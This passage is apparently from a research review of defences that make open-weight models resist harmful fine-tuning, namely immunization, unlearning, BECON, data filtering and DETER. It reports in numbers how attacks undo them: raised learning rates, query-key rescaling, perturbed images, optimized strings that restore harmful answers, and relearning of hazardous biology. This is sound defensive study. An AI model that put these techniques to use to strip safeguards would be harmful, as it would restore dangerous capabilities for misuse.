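With SGD, immunization lowers the attacker's score by 2 to 6 points. Adam narrows the gap on all four datasets, as we would expect if uneven curvature causes it. The immunized model trained with Adam also beats the original trained with SGD on all four, so switching to this common optimizer more than makes up for the loss.

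The delay can be shorter than the averages suggest. On flowers, the immunized model had caught up with the original by the 50th pass, scoring 78.7% against 78.1%. On Stanford Cars and VMMRdb, it was still 4 to 5 points behind.

Li and colleagues also altered the attacker's training photographs, changing each pixel by at most one brightness level out of 255. They chose the changes to help a simulated probe learn and to spread the features over more directions. Protection fell to −2% on cars, 3% on food and −1% on flowers, but was still 27% on VMMRdb. Random noise of the same strength made almost no difference on food or flowers. The attack took far more effort than switching to Adam and gained less, reaching 46.5% on food and 75.9% on flowers.

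The VMMRdb result fits with how the features changed. Li and colleagues estimated how many directions the features effectively occupy. Immunization lowered this number on every dataset. The altered photographs raised it again, but on VMMRdb they reversed only about half of the drop. Even in the original network the number was only about 2 out of 512, probably because the calculation does not subtract the average feature vector, which then dominates everything else. Subtracting that average is routine before whitening. Li and colleagues do not report testing whitening or an exact solution, which would show directly how much of the remaining gap is due only to slow training.

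Probes on models defended with CLAMP followed a similar pattern. When the attacker used ten times the learning rate, protection fell from 38% to 23% on cars and from 21% to 7% on flowers. With altered photographs, the immunized model learned VMMRdb better than the original did, so protection was −9%.

How well the defence works also depends on the developer's data. A developer who has no real examples of the harmful task might generate them from the class names. When Li and colleagues did this for condition-number immunization, by the 50th pass the probe did at least as well on the immunized model as on the original, on all three datasets they tried.

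### Adapters on immunized image generators

The image-generator tests used adapters to teach Stable Diffusion the styles of five artists. The table gives the average protection across the five, calculated from the separate results for each artist.

| What the attacker changed | IMMA | CLAMP |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20.0% | 29.5% |
| Training pictures from a different generator | 13.3% | 21.3% |
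| A description of the style instead of the artist's name | 9.1% | 23.6% |
| Attention weights rescaled by a factor of 10 | 8.1% | 9.6% |
| Learning rate ten times higher | 3.5% | 9.2% |

The higher learning rate was the most effective single change against both defences. It barely affected the original model, so protection fell because the immunized models learned the styles better. Rescaling probably works similarly. The adapter's updates act ten times more strongly through two of the four attention matrices and ten times more weakly through the other two, so the attacker in effect changes each matrix's learning rate.

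Leaving out the artist's name was especially effective against IMMA. Li and colleagues found that immunization made the layers that process the prompt respond 58 to 111 times more strongly to the protected artist's name, but only 11 to 15 times more strongly to other artists' names. Much of the protection therefore depended on the name rather than the style.

MIMA did worst. Its average protection over four groups of artists was 20.8% against the expected attack and −5.3% when the attack used ten times the learning rate. At the higher rate, the immunized model imitated every artist better than the unprotected model did.

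Li and colleagues also tested CLAMP's effect on refusals, rather than hazardous knowledge, in three small language models trained to refuse harmful requests. Ordinary harmful fine-tuning left the share of harmful answers below 5%. When the training requests included a string of text optimized against the immunized model, the share rose to between about 60% and 82%. In one model it reached 59.8%, compared with 57.8% for the unprotected model trained on the same requests.

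### Defenders who anticipate the change

A developer could try to prepare for such attacks. Li and colleagues immunized models with IMMA using five different prompts, then attacked them with a description that left out the artist's name. Protection averaged 8.8%, compared with 9.1% for ordinary IMMA. But all five prompts contained the artist's name, so this is weak evidence that immunizing with descriptions that omit it would fail.

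In their other, fairer test, they raised the learning rate in the simulated attack to match the real attacker's, which was three times the usual rate. IMMA's average protection was 6.0%, compared with 6.8% when the rates did not match. CLAMP's average fell from 20.6% to 14.7%, and its protection was lower for all five artists. CLAMP may have done worse because its other settings suited the old rate. A developer who adjusted all the settings together might do better, but would still have to guess which rate the attacker will use.

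### Flattening the ground around the released weights

*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* argues that a large condition number does not guarantee slow training. In the two-weight example, a harmful task that needs only the first weight can be learned in one step, even though the condition number is 10,000. The paper's method, BECON, is therefore also designed to put the model on a plateau, where the harmful loss hardly changes in any direction.

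BECON takes a short step of length ρ in the direction that lowers the harmful loss fastest. If g is the gradient, the loss falls by about

L(θ) − L(θ − ρg/‖g‖) ≈ ρ‖g‖

Training the model to limit this decrease also makes the gradient small. A separate term increases the condition number. The full Hessian of a language model is too large to compute, so BECON estimates the condition number from the gradients of small batches.

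The plateau term seems to account for most of the reduction in harmful answers. In a test where a fifth of a customer's fine-tuning data was harmful, without either term, 23.9% of a model's answers to malicious prompts were harmful. The condition-number term alone reduced this to 20.1%, the plateau term alone to 10.4%, and both together to 3.7%.

In the open-weight tests, the attacker used only harmful data. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers from Llama-2-7B after adapter attacks of different lengths.

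| Defence | 5 passes | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BECON | 1.0% | 3.4% | 27.5% | 50.2% | 52.5% |
| RepNoise | 13.0% | 16.3% | 15.7% | 43.4% | 55.8% |
| TAR | 42.6% | 50.6% | 54.5% | 55.1% | 54.9% |

BECON was clearly the best against short attacks, but RepNoise did better at 20 and 50 passes. The paper says BECON still resisted attacks of 75 to 100 passes, but by then more than half of its answers were harmful and it was only a few points better than the others. A higher learning rate also broke BECON quickly. In five passes, harmful answers rose from 1.0% to 34.3% when the rate was five times higher, and to 47.9% when it was ten times higher.

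The most encouraging result concerns hazardous knowledge. After unlearning with NPO, Zephyr-7B scored 26% on WMDP's biology questions. Three passes of relearning raised this to 51%, but a model that also had BECON stayed at 26%. In a test with 60 relearning examples, the model scored 63% without BECON and 36% with it. These attacks are small, and the refusal tests suggest that longer training or a higher learning rate could change the result.

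A plateau for the released weights need not be one for a new readout. Suppose a probe starts with all its weights at zero and the attacker has equally many examples of each of C classes. The average gradient for the row of class c is then

(μ̄ − μ_c) / C

where μ_c is that class's mean feature vector and μ̄ is the mean over all classes. It depends only on the features, and not on how flat the loss is around the model's own weights. For the gradient to be zero, every class has to have the same mean. The probe's loss is convex, so a zero gradient at the start would also mean that no linear probe could do better than guessing on the training data. A true plateau would therefore make the task impossible for a linear probe, whereas a merely small gradient might disappear once the attacker rescales the features.

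### Features shared with permitted tasks

All these defences have to treat harmful and permitted tasks differently, which is difficult if both rely on the same features. In the linear model, if the harmful data's matrix K is a multiple of the permitted data's, the two Hessians are multiples of each other for every θ. They therefore always have the same condition number, so no θ can immunize the model.

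Immunization can be possible even when the main directions of the two datasets line up in the same order, although Zheng and colleagues make the broader claim that no θ can then maximize the harmful condition number and minimize the permitted one together. If K is diag(100, 1) for the permitted data and diag(2, 1) for the harmful data, for example, θ = diag(1, 10) lowers the permitted condition number from 100 to 1 and raises the harmful one from 2 to 50.

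The Hessian also does not depend on the labels. Two tasks that use the same photographs, such as naming a truck's manufacturer and naming its colour, therefore have the same K, and by Zheng and colleagues' definition no θ can immunize a model against one while permitting the other. In practice, a θ that shrank only the directions relevant to manufacturers would slow learning of that task and leave colour easy to learn. The condition number does not capture this difference because it does not depend on which directions a task uses.

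The same overlap limits how much harmful information a developer can remove. Suppose the features are uncorrelated and equally spread out, and the harmful answer depends on a single direction in feature space. The developer deletes everything outside the set of directions that the permitted tasks need. If the harmful direction is at an angle φ to this permitted set, the best linear readout can still explain a share cos²φ of the variation in the harmful answer, which is 3% at 80 degrees and 75% at 30 degrees.

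Li and colleagues' results may reflect the same limit. With SGD, condition-number immunization gave 21% protection on Stanford Cars and 36% on VMMRdb, where the original ImageNet features were least useful. Protection was only 5 to 6% on the food and flower datasets, where those features worked much better. But protection is a relative measure, so a similar drop in accuracy gives a higher figure when accuracy is low. Accuracy fell by 2 to 6 percentage points on all four datasets.

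A general-purpose language model has thousands of permitted tasks, many involving ordinary biology or programming, whereas an image classifier may have only one. Each added task may require the developer to keep more directions, and never fewer, so a readout can recover as much or more about the harmful task.

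## Removing or withholding the information itself

A developer could aim for features that contain no information about the harmful task, a stricter goal than making the features hard to use. Unlearning would have to erase that information from the model, and filtering training data would have to keep it out. In *Removing Information Content*, Rosati and colleagues show that neither method can guarantee slow relearning, because a model can contain no information about a task and still be one training step away from doing it.

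### What zero information means

Deeb and Roger used mutual information to define what a model's weights reveal about a fact. It can also measure how much the features Z reveal about the label Y:

I(Y; Z) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before anyone sees the features, and H(Y | Z) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards.

When the mutual information is zero, seeing the features doesn't change the probability of any class. If cats, dogs and trucks are equally common, a readout does best by giving every photograph a probability of one third for each class, and its average loss can't fall below H(Y). Unlike a limit on usable information, this limit holds for any readout, however large or well trained. Later layers can't help either, because their only input is Z.

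The guarantee covers only Z and whatever the network computes from it. The layers before Z may still represent trucks.

### Relearning in one step

Rosati and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has a single weight, a. The input X is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the correct label is Y = X, and the model outputs aX. The developer releases it with a = 0, so the output is always zero and contains no information about Y.

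An attacker trains a on the squared error. Since Y = X and X² = 1, the loss is

½(aX − Y)² = ½(a − 1)²

The gradient of the loss with respect to a is a − 1, which equals −1 at release, when a is 0. One step with a learning rate of 1 changes a to 1, and the model is then right every time.

Setting a to zero left the feature X intact but disconnected it from the output, much as flipping the truck row disconnected the truck features. A probe placed one layer before the output would get every answer right, even though a probe on the output itself would find nothing.

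Suppose a layer computes Z = Wφ(x) + b from frozen features φ(x), and the developer trains W and b to make Z equal a fixed vector u for every input. RMU has a similar aim for hazardous text. The best solution is W = 0 and b = u, which leaves Z with no information about x. But a small change in W still affects Z as it did before the removal, because that effect depends only on φ(x), which is frozen.

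Zero information doesn't guarantee fast relearning either. In the two-weight example from the section on resets, all three releases output zero for every input, but ordinary fine-tuning works on two of them and gets stuck on the third.

### An empty layer in Pythia-160M

Rosati and colleagues built a similar case in Pythia-160M, a small open-weight language model. They froze the model and trained a head to sort AG News stories into four topics. The head consisted of three matrices. B reduces the model's final features to 64 numbers, A mixes them, and C turns the result into four topic scores. They then set A to zero, so its output was zero for every story, and multiplied B by a scale s. The attack trained only A, for 500 steps at a fixed learning rate.

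| Scale s | Median steps to 70% accuracy | Accuracy on new stories after 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 85.3% |
| 0.25 | 6 | 84.3% |
| 0.05 | 51 | 80.0% |
| 0.02 | 306 | 83.1% |
| 0.01 | Not reached | 31.4% |
| 0.001 | Not reached | 26.5% |

All these releases give identical outputs and have zero information in the emptied layer. Those with a small s look resistant only because the attacker's learning rate is too low for them. Scaling B by s has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by s², so at s = 0.01 an attacker who raises the rate from 0.1 to 1,000 gets the same training run as at s = 1.

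The capability came back in one step largely because of how the test was designed. B and C had both learned the news task and stayed in place, so the attacker only had to rebuild the missing link between them. The experiment shows that an empty layer is little evidence about the rest of a model, but it doesn't show how fast a model would learn the task if no part of it had been trained on it.

### Query-key rescaling

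As explained in the section on inserted layers, a guarantee based on the information in a model's outputs also has to hold for whichever version of the model trains fastest while producing the same outputs. Rescaling the attention weights is an easy way to make other versions of a language model with the same outputs.

Attention relates tokens to one another by using a matrix W_Q to compute a vector q from one token and a matrix W_K to compute a vector k from another, then scoring the pair by the product q·k. If the attacker multiplies W_Q by α and divides W_K by α, every score stays the same, but training changes because the gradient for each matrix depends on the size of the other.

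Suppose q and k are single weights whose product is 1, and the task requires a product of 2. The loss is ½(qk − 2)² and the learning rate is 0.01.

| Weights at release | Product at release | Product after one step |
|---|---|---|
| q = 1, k = 1 | 1 | 1.02 |
| q = 10, k = 0.1 | 1 | 2.00 |
| q = 30, k = 1/30 | 1 | 10.00 |

In the second row, a single step reaches the target. In the third, the step overshoots so far that the model ends up further from the target than it started. Rescaling can therefore speed up or disrupt training, depending on the factor and the learning rate.

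### Scrubbing BERT-Tiny

Rosati and colleagues tried this on BERT-Tiny, a two-block version of BERT. They taught it the four news topics, then scrubbed its ability to tell World stories from Business stories. The scrubbing pushed those stories' features at every layer towards those of randomly chosen Sports and Sci/Tech stories. They then fine-tuned the whole model on the two scrubbed topics until it reached 75% accuracy with a low loss, and reported results for the fastest of three learning rates.

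| Model | Accuracy, World or Business | Usable information, last layer | Steps to relearn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taught, not scrubbed | 91.7% | 0.457 nats | 0 |
| Scrubbed, three runs | 53.4% | 0.115 nats | 252 ± 67 |
| Pretrained, never taught the topics | About 50% | Not given | 75 ± 5 |
| Random weights | 50.0% | 0.140 nats | Over 1,000 |
| Scrubbed, one run | Not given separately | Not given separately | 280 |
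| The same run, rescaled with α = 32 | Unchanged | Unchanged | 25 |

At the last layer, a linear readout recovered slightly less information from the scrubbed model than from a network with random weights. The scrubbed model still relearned the topics at least four times as fast as the random network on average, but this doesn't prove that the knowledge survived. A pretrained model that had never been taught the topics learned them in only 75 steps, so general features from pretraining are enough to explain fast learning. The scrubbed model was slower to teach than this pretrained model, which had skipped the news training.

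However, the two models differ in other ways. The scrubbed model classified the retained topics correctly 96.3% of the time, compared with 34.1% for the untaught one, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the scrubbed model's speed came from leftover knowledge of World and Business.

The rescaled model has the same outputs and features as the original, so a change in information can't explain the drop from 280 steps to 25. But the drop comes from a single run, and both versions did best at the highest of the three learning rates. An even higher rate might have helped the original more and narrowed the gap.

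### What a filter removes

For data filtering, the relevant quantity is the mutual information between the harmful documents and the model's final weights. This is zero if the filter removes all of those documents and nothing else in training depends on them. Even then, the model can learn about the subject from other sources. For example, a model trained without a particular paper on a virus may still learn most of the biology in it from textbooks.

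The one-weight model fits this case too. If *a* starts at zero and training never changes it, the weights contain no information about the harmful data, and the model still learns the task in one step.

Conversely, a model can retain all the information yet give an attacker almost no head start. In an example from Rosati and colleagues, a weight θ starts at 0 and trains once on a harmful label Y, which is +1 or −1, and then on harmless examples labelled 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, the harmful example moves θ to 0.1Y, and twenty harmless examples then shrink it to about 0.012Y. The sign of θ still reveals Y with certainty, but an attacker who fine-tunes θ on Y saves only about a tenth of a step compared with starting from zero.

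They also varied when Pythia-160M was trained on news topics during a long run on ordinary web text. The attack, which froze the network and trained only a linear head, tended to need fewer steps when the news training came later, with a sharp drop near the end of the run. The amount of news training was the same each time, so exposure to the data did not by itself determine how easily a linear head could use it.

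### Deep Ignorance

The filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained are the main test of withholding information at scale. They trained each model on 500 billion tokens of general text, then on 50 billion tokens with a higher share of instructional and specialist text. The filter used key terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 biology papers in WMDP's forget set. The stronger version removed every document containing at least two of these terms. A weaker version passed such documents to a trained classifier in the second stage and restored those classified as harmless.

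Filtering took less than 1% of the total training compute, and the researchers saw no loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension. The attacks fine-tuned the models on the biology papers for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after pretraining.

Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia articles gives clearer evidence that the knowledge was missing. It quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that trains adapters to scramble the features of harmful text, but it did not raise the filtered models' biology scores. Text with no hazardous biology can restore access to knowledge a model already has, but it can't supply missing facts.

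An attacker can still supply those facts in the prompt. The filtered models did well on the questions when O'Brien and colleagues gave them a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence they tested withstood fine-tuning combined with such passages.

Ten thousand steps takes little computation in absolute terms. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one of these attacks cost about $50 in computing. O'Brien and colleagues agree that an attacker who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands, and argue that good data is harder to get. Making the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000, and real hazardous material could be harder to assemble.

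### Does rescaling erase the advantage?

Rosati and colleagues applied query-key rescaling to the strongly filtered model and its unfiltered counterpart. They trained each model on 1,173 of WMDP's biology questions and tested it on the remaining 100. Each run lasted 293 updates, and the table gives averages over three runs.

| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-out questions | Median updates to 60% on training questions |
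|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rescaled to train faster | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to train slower | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

Rescaling closed the whole gap on the training questions, but only 8.7 points of the 14.7-point gap on the held-out questions. The held-out score matters more because a model can memorize answers to training questions without any relevant knowledge. The remaining six-point gap is uncertain because there were only 100 questions and three runs, but it is what we would expect if the unfiltered model had been trained on papers that the filtered model had not.

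The comparison also lacks a control, because the rescaling that made the filtered model faster was not tried on the unfiltered model, which got only one that made it slower. The same rescaling might have sped up the unfiltered model too and restored the gap. All the runs used plain gradient descent at a single learning rate, so changing the rate might have had a similar effect.

The attacker trained on questions from the same benchmark, so shared facts and test-taking shortcuts could account for some of the held-out gains. The gains therefore don't show that the filter had left hazardous knowledge in the model.

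The paper's introduction makes a much stronger claim about these results than its discussion does. The introduction calls the resistance that O'Brien's team found "simply artifacts of the parameterization chosen to represent the model" and suggests that filtering may add little or nothing. The discussion says only that zero information can't certify resistance by itself, and allows that filtering may still slow an attack. The proofs support this narrower claim. The experiment shows that the filter's advantage in a short attack depends partly on how the weights are scaled. It doesn't show what would happen over 10,000 steps of training on papers, because it tested neither attacks that long nor that kind of data.

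### DETER

Filtering leaves a model untrained on a subject, but a developer can also train the model against that subject. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tested a method for this, *DETER*, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They trained models of up to 1.03 billion parameters from scratch on text with the most medical fifth removed. After every 50 ordinary steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the removed documents to raise the model's loss on them.

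They then fine-tuned each model on PubMed, a collection of medical papers, until it predicted new PubMed text as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. The table shows how many million fine-tuning tokens this took. Token filtering, from *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026), hides individual medical words and passages instead of removing whole documents.

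| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest model size, DETER required just over 20 times as many tokens as document filtering alone. The timing of the intervention seems to matter a great deal. At 521 million parameters, DETER required 13.5 times as many tokens as filtering, while gradient ascent on the same documents after pretraining required only 1.06 times as many.

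The side effects were small at the largest size. The loss on ordinary text was only 0.01 higher than the unfiltered model's. The effect on biology was larger, but not much larger than that of filtering alone.

In absolute terms, the protection is still weak. The 2.09 million tokens are only 0.010% of the model's pretraining tokens, and every method in the table failed within the attack's budget. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained each model only once, so chance may explain some of the differences between model sizes.

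A model can predict PubMed text well without knowing medicine. At 521 million parameters, the filtered model matched the unfiltered one on PubMed after 0.12 million tokens, but it had not improved on medical questions. It had probably learned the style and vocabulary of medical papers before many of the facts. Teaching medicine therefore takes more training than the table suggests, for both filtering and DETER. On medical questions, DETER stayed ahead of document filtering throughout a longer attack, but by the end it was no better than token filtering.

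DETER's large effect before any attack suggests a possible weakness. In the largest model, filtering alone raised the loss on PubMed by 0.21, while DETER raised it by 8.04. The larger increase means the model gives the right tokens about 3,000 times less probability than an unfiltered model does, so it has learned to avoid medical text as well as lacking medical knowledge. In image classifiers, raising the loss on a class can train the head to reject that class and leave the features intact. If DETER works partly in this way, resetting the last layers might undo much of its effect with little compute. Glarou and Jaggi tested only fine-tuning, and suggest comparing the models' internal features as future work.

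### New components on filtered models

No one seems to have published a test of new heads or reset layers on a filtered general-purpose language model. O'Brien and colleagues partly tested adapters by using LoRA in two of their four fine-tuning runs, but they report only the average of all four, so we can't tell whether adapters did better or worse than full fine-tuning. They also trained small changes to the features at several layers, a method similar to learning an input. These changes worked surprisingly well on multiple-choice questions but failed when the model had to judge each answer without seeing the others. The researchers suspect that the attack taught the model test-taking shortcuts.

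Two tests of new readouts use biological models. Maiwald and colleagues pretrained protein models of several sizes with and without viral proteins. In one test, they froze each model and trained a linear probe to predict which distant parts of a protein touch when it folds. They trained the probe on only 20 proteins, none of them viral, so it could not have learned about viruses from those examples.

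Filtering lowered the probe's precision on viral proteins by only 1.6 to 2.8 percentage points in the three largest models. Viral and non-viral proteins fold according to the same physics, so features learned from one group work for the other. This is the clearest evidence that filtering a subject out of the training data can leave most of the features a probe uses intact. The loss was larger on tasks that depend more on the viruses themselves, such as predicting the effects of mutations.

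Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, draw a stronger conclusion from weaker evidence. They trained linear probes on Evo 2, a genome model whose developers had excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. The probes' predictions of mutation effects had a correlation of 0.159 with laboratory measurements, similar to the correlation for a protein model that had trained on viruses. They conclude that Evo 2 already encoded the knowledge that the filter was meant to keep out.

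But the probes trained on thousands of labelled mutations from the same experiments they were tested on, so they may have learned some of the pattern from those labels. Probes on Llama, a text model not designed for DNA, reached about two thirds of Evo 2's correlation. There is also no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison. The result could therefore come from general features and the probes' training, even if Evo 2 contains no information about the excluded viruses.

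### Recovery and teaching

If a filter removed all the target information from the training data, an attacker has nothing to recover, and any improvement must come from general features, the attacker's own data or both. The filtered model is in effect the reference that most unlearning studies lack, a model trained from scratch without the target data. Its unfiltered counterpart shows what training on the excluded data would have added.

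Studies of filtering often use "recovery" more loosely. Maiwald and colleagues count a protein model as recovered once it matches the unfiltered model's score, which cost less than $80 in computing even at 3 billion parameters. They did this by fine-tuning on the viral proteins they had removed, which taught the model the missing information. In a separate test, fine-tuning a filtered model on mutation data from non-viral proteins only closed 63% of its original gap to the unfiltered model on viral proteins. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, which stayed well ahead, so the result shows how far general skills can carry over without any viral data.

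Deeb and Roger's test with independent facts could distinguish between the explanations in a language model. An evaluator would train the same new component on the filtered and unfiltered models, using some of the facts, and test both on the rest. If only the unfiltered model improves on the held-out facts, the filter has kept those facts out. If the filtered model improves too, the filter has missed some documents, the model can infer the facts from permitted knowledge, or the component has learned shortcuts. Repeating the test with invented facts, which neither model could have learned in training, would reveal any shortcuts.

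A filtered model would probably do better on such a test than an unlearned model, especially when the new component is small. A four-way probe has enough parameters to reconnect knowledge already in the features, but far too few to store the contents of thousands of papers. A large adapter or a block of reset layers could hold much more, but the attacker would have to find those papers and train on them.
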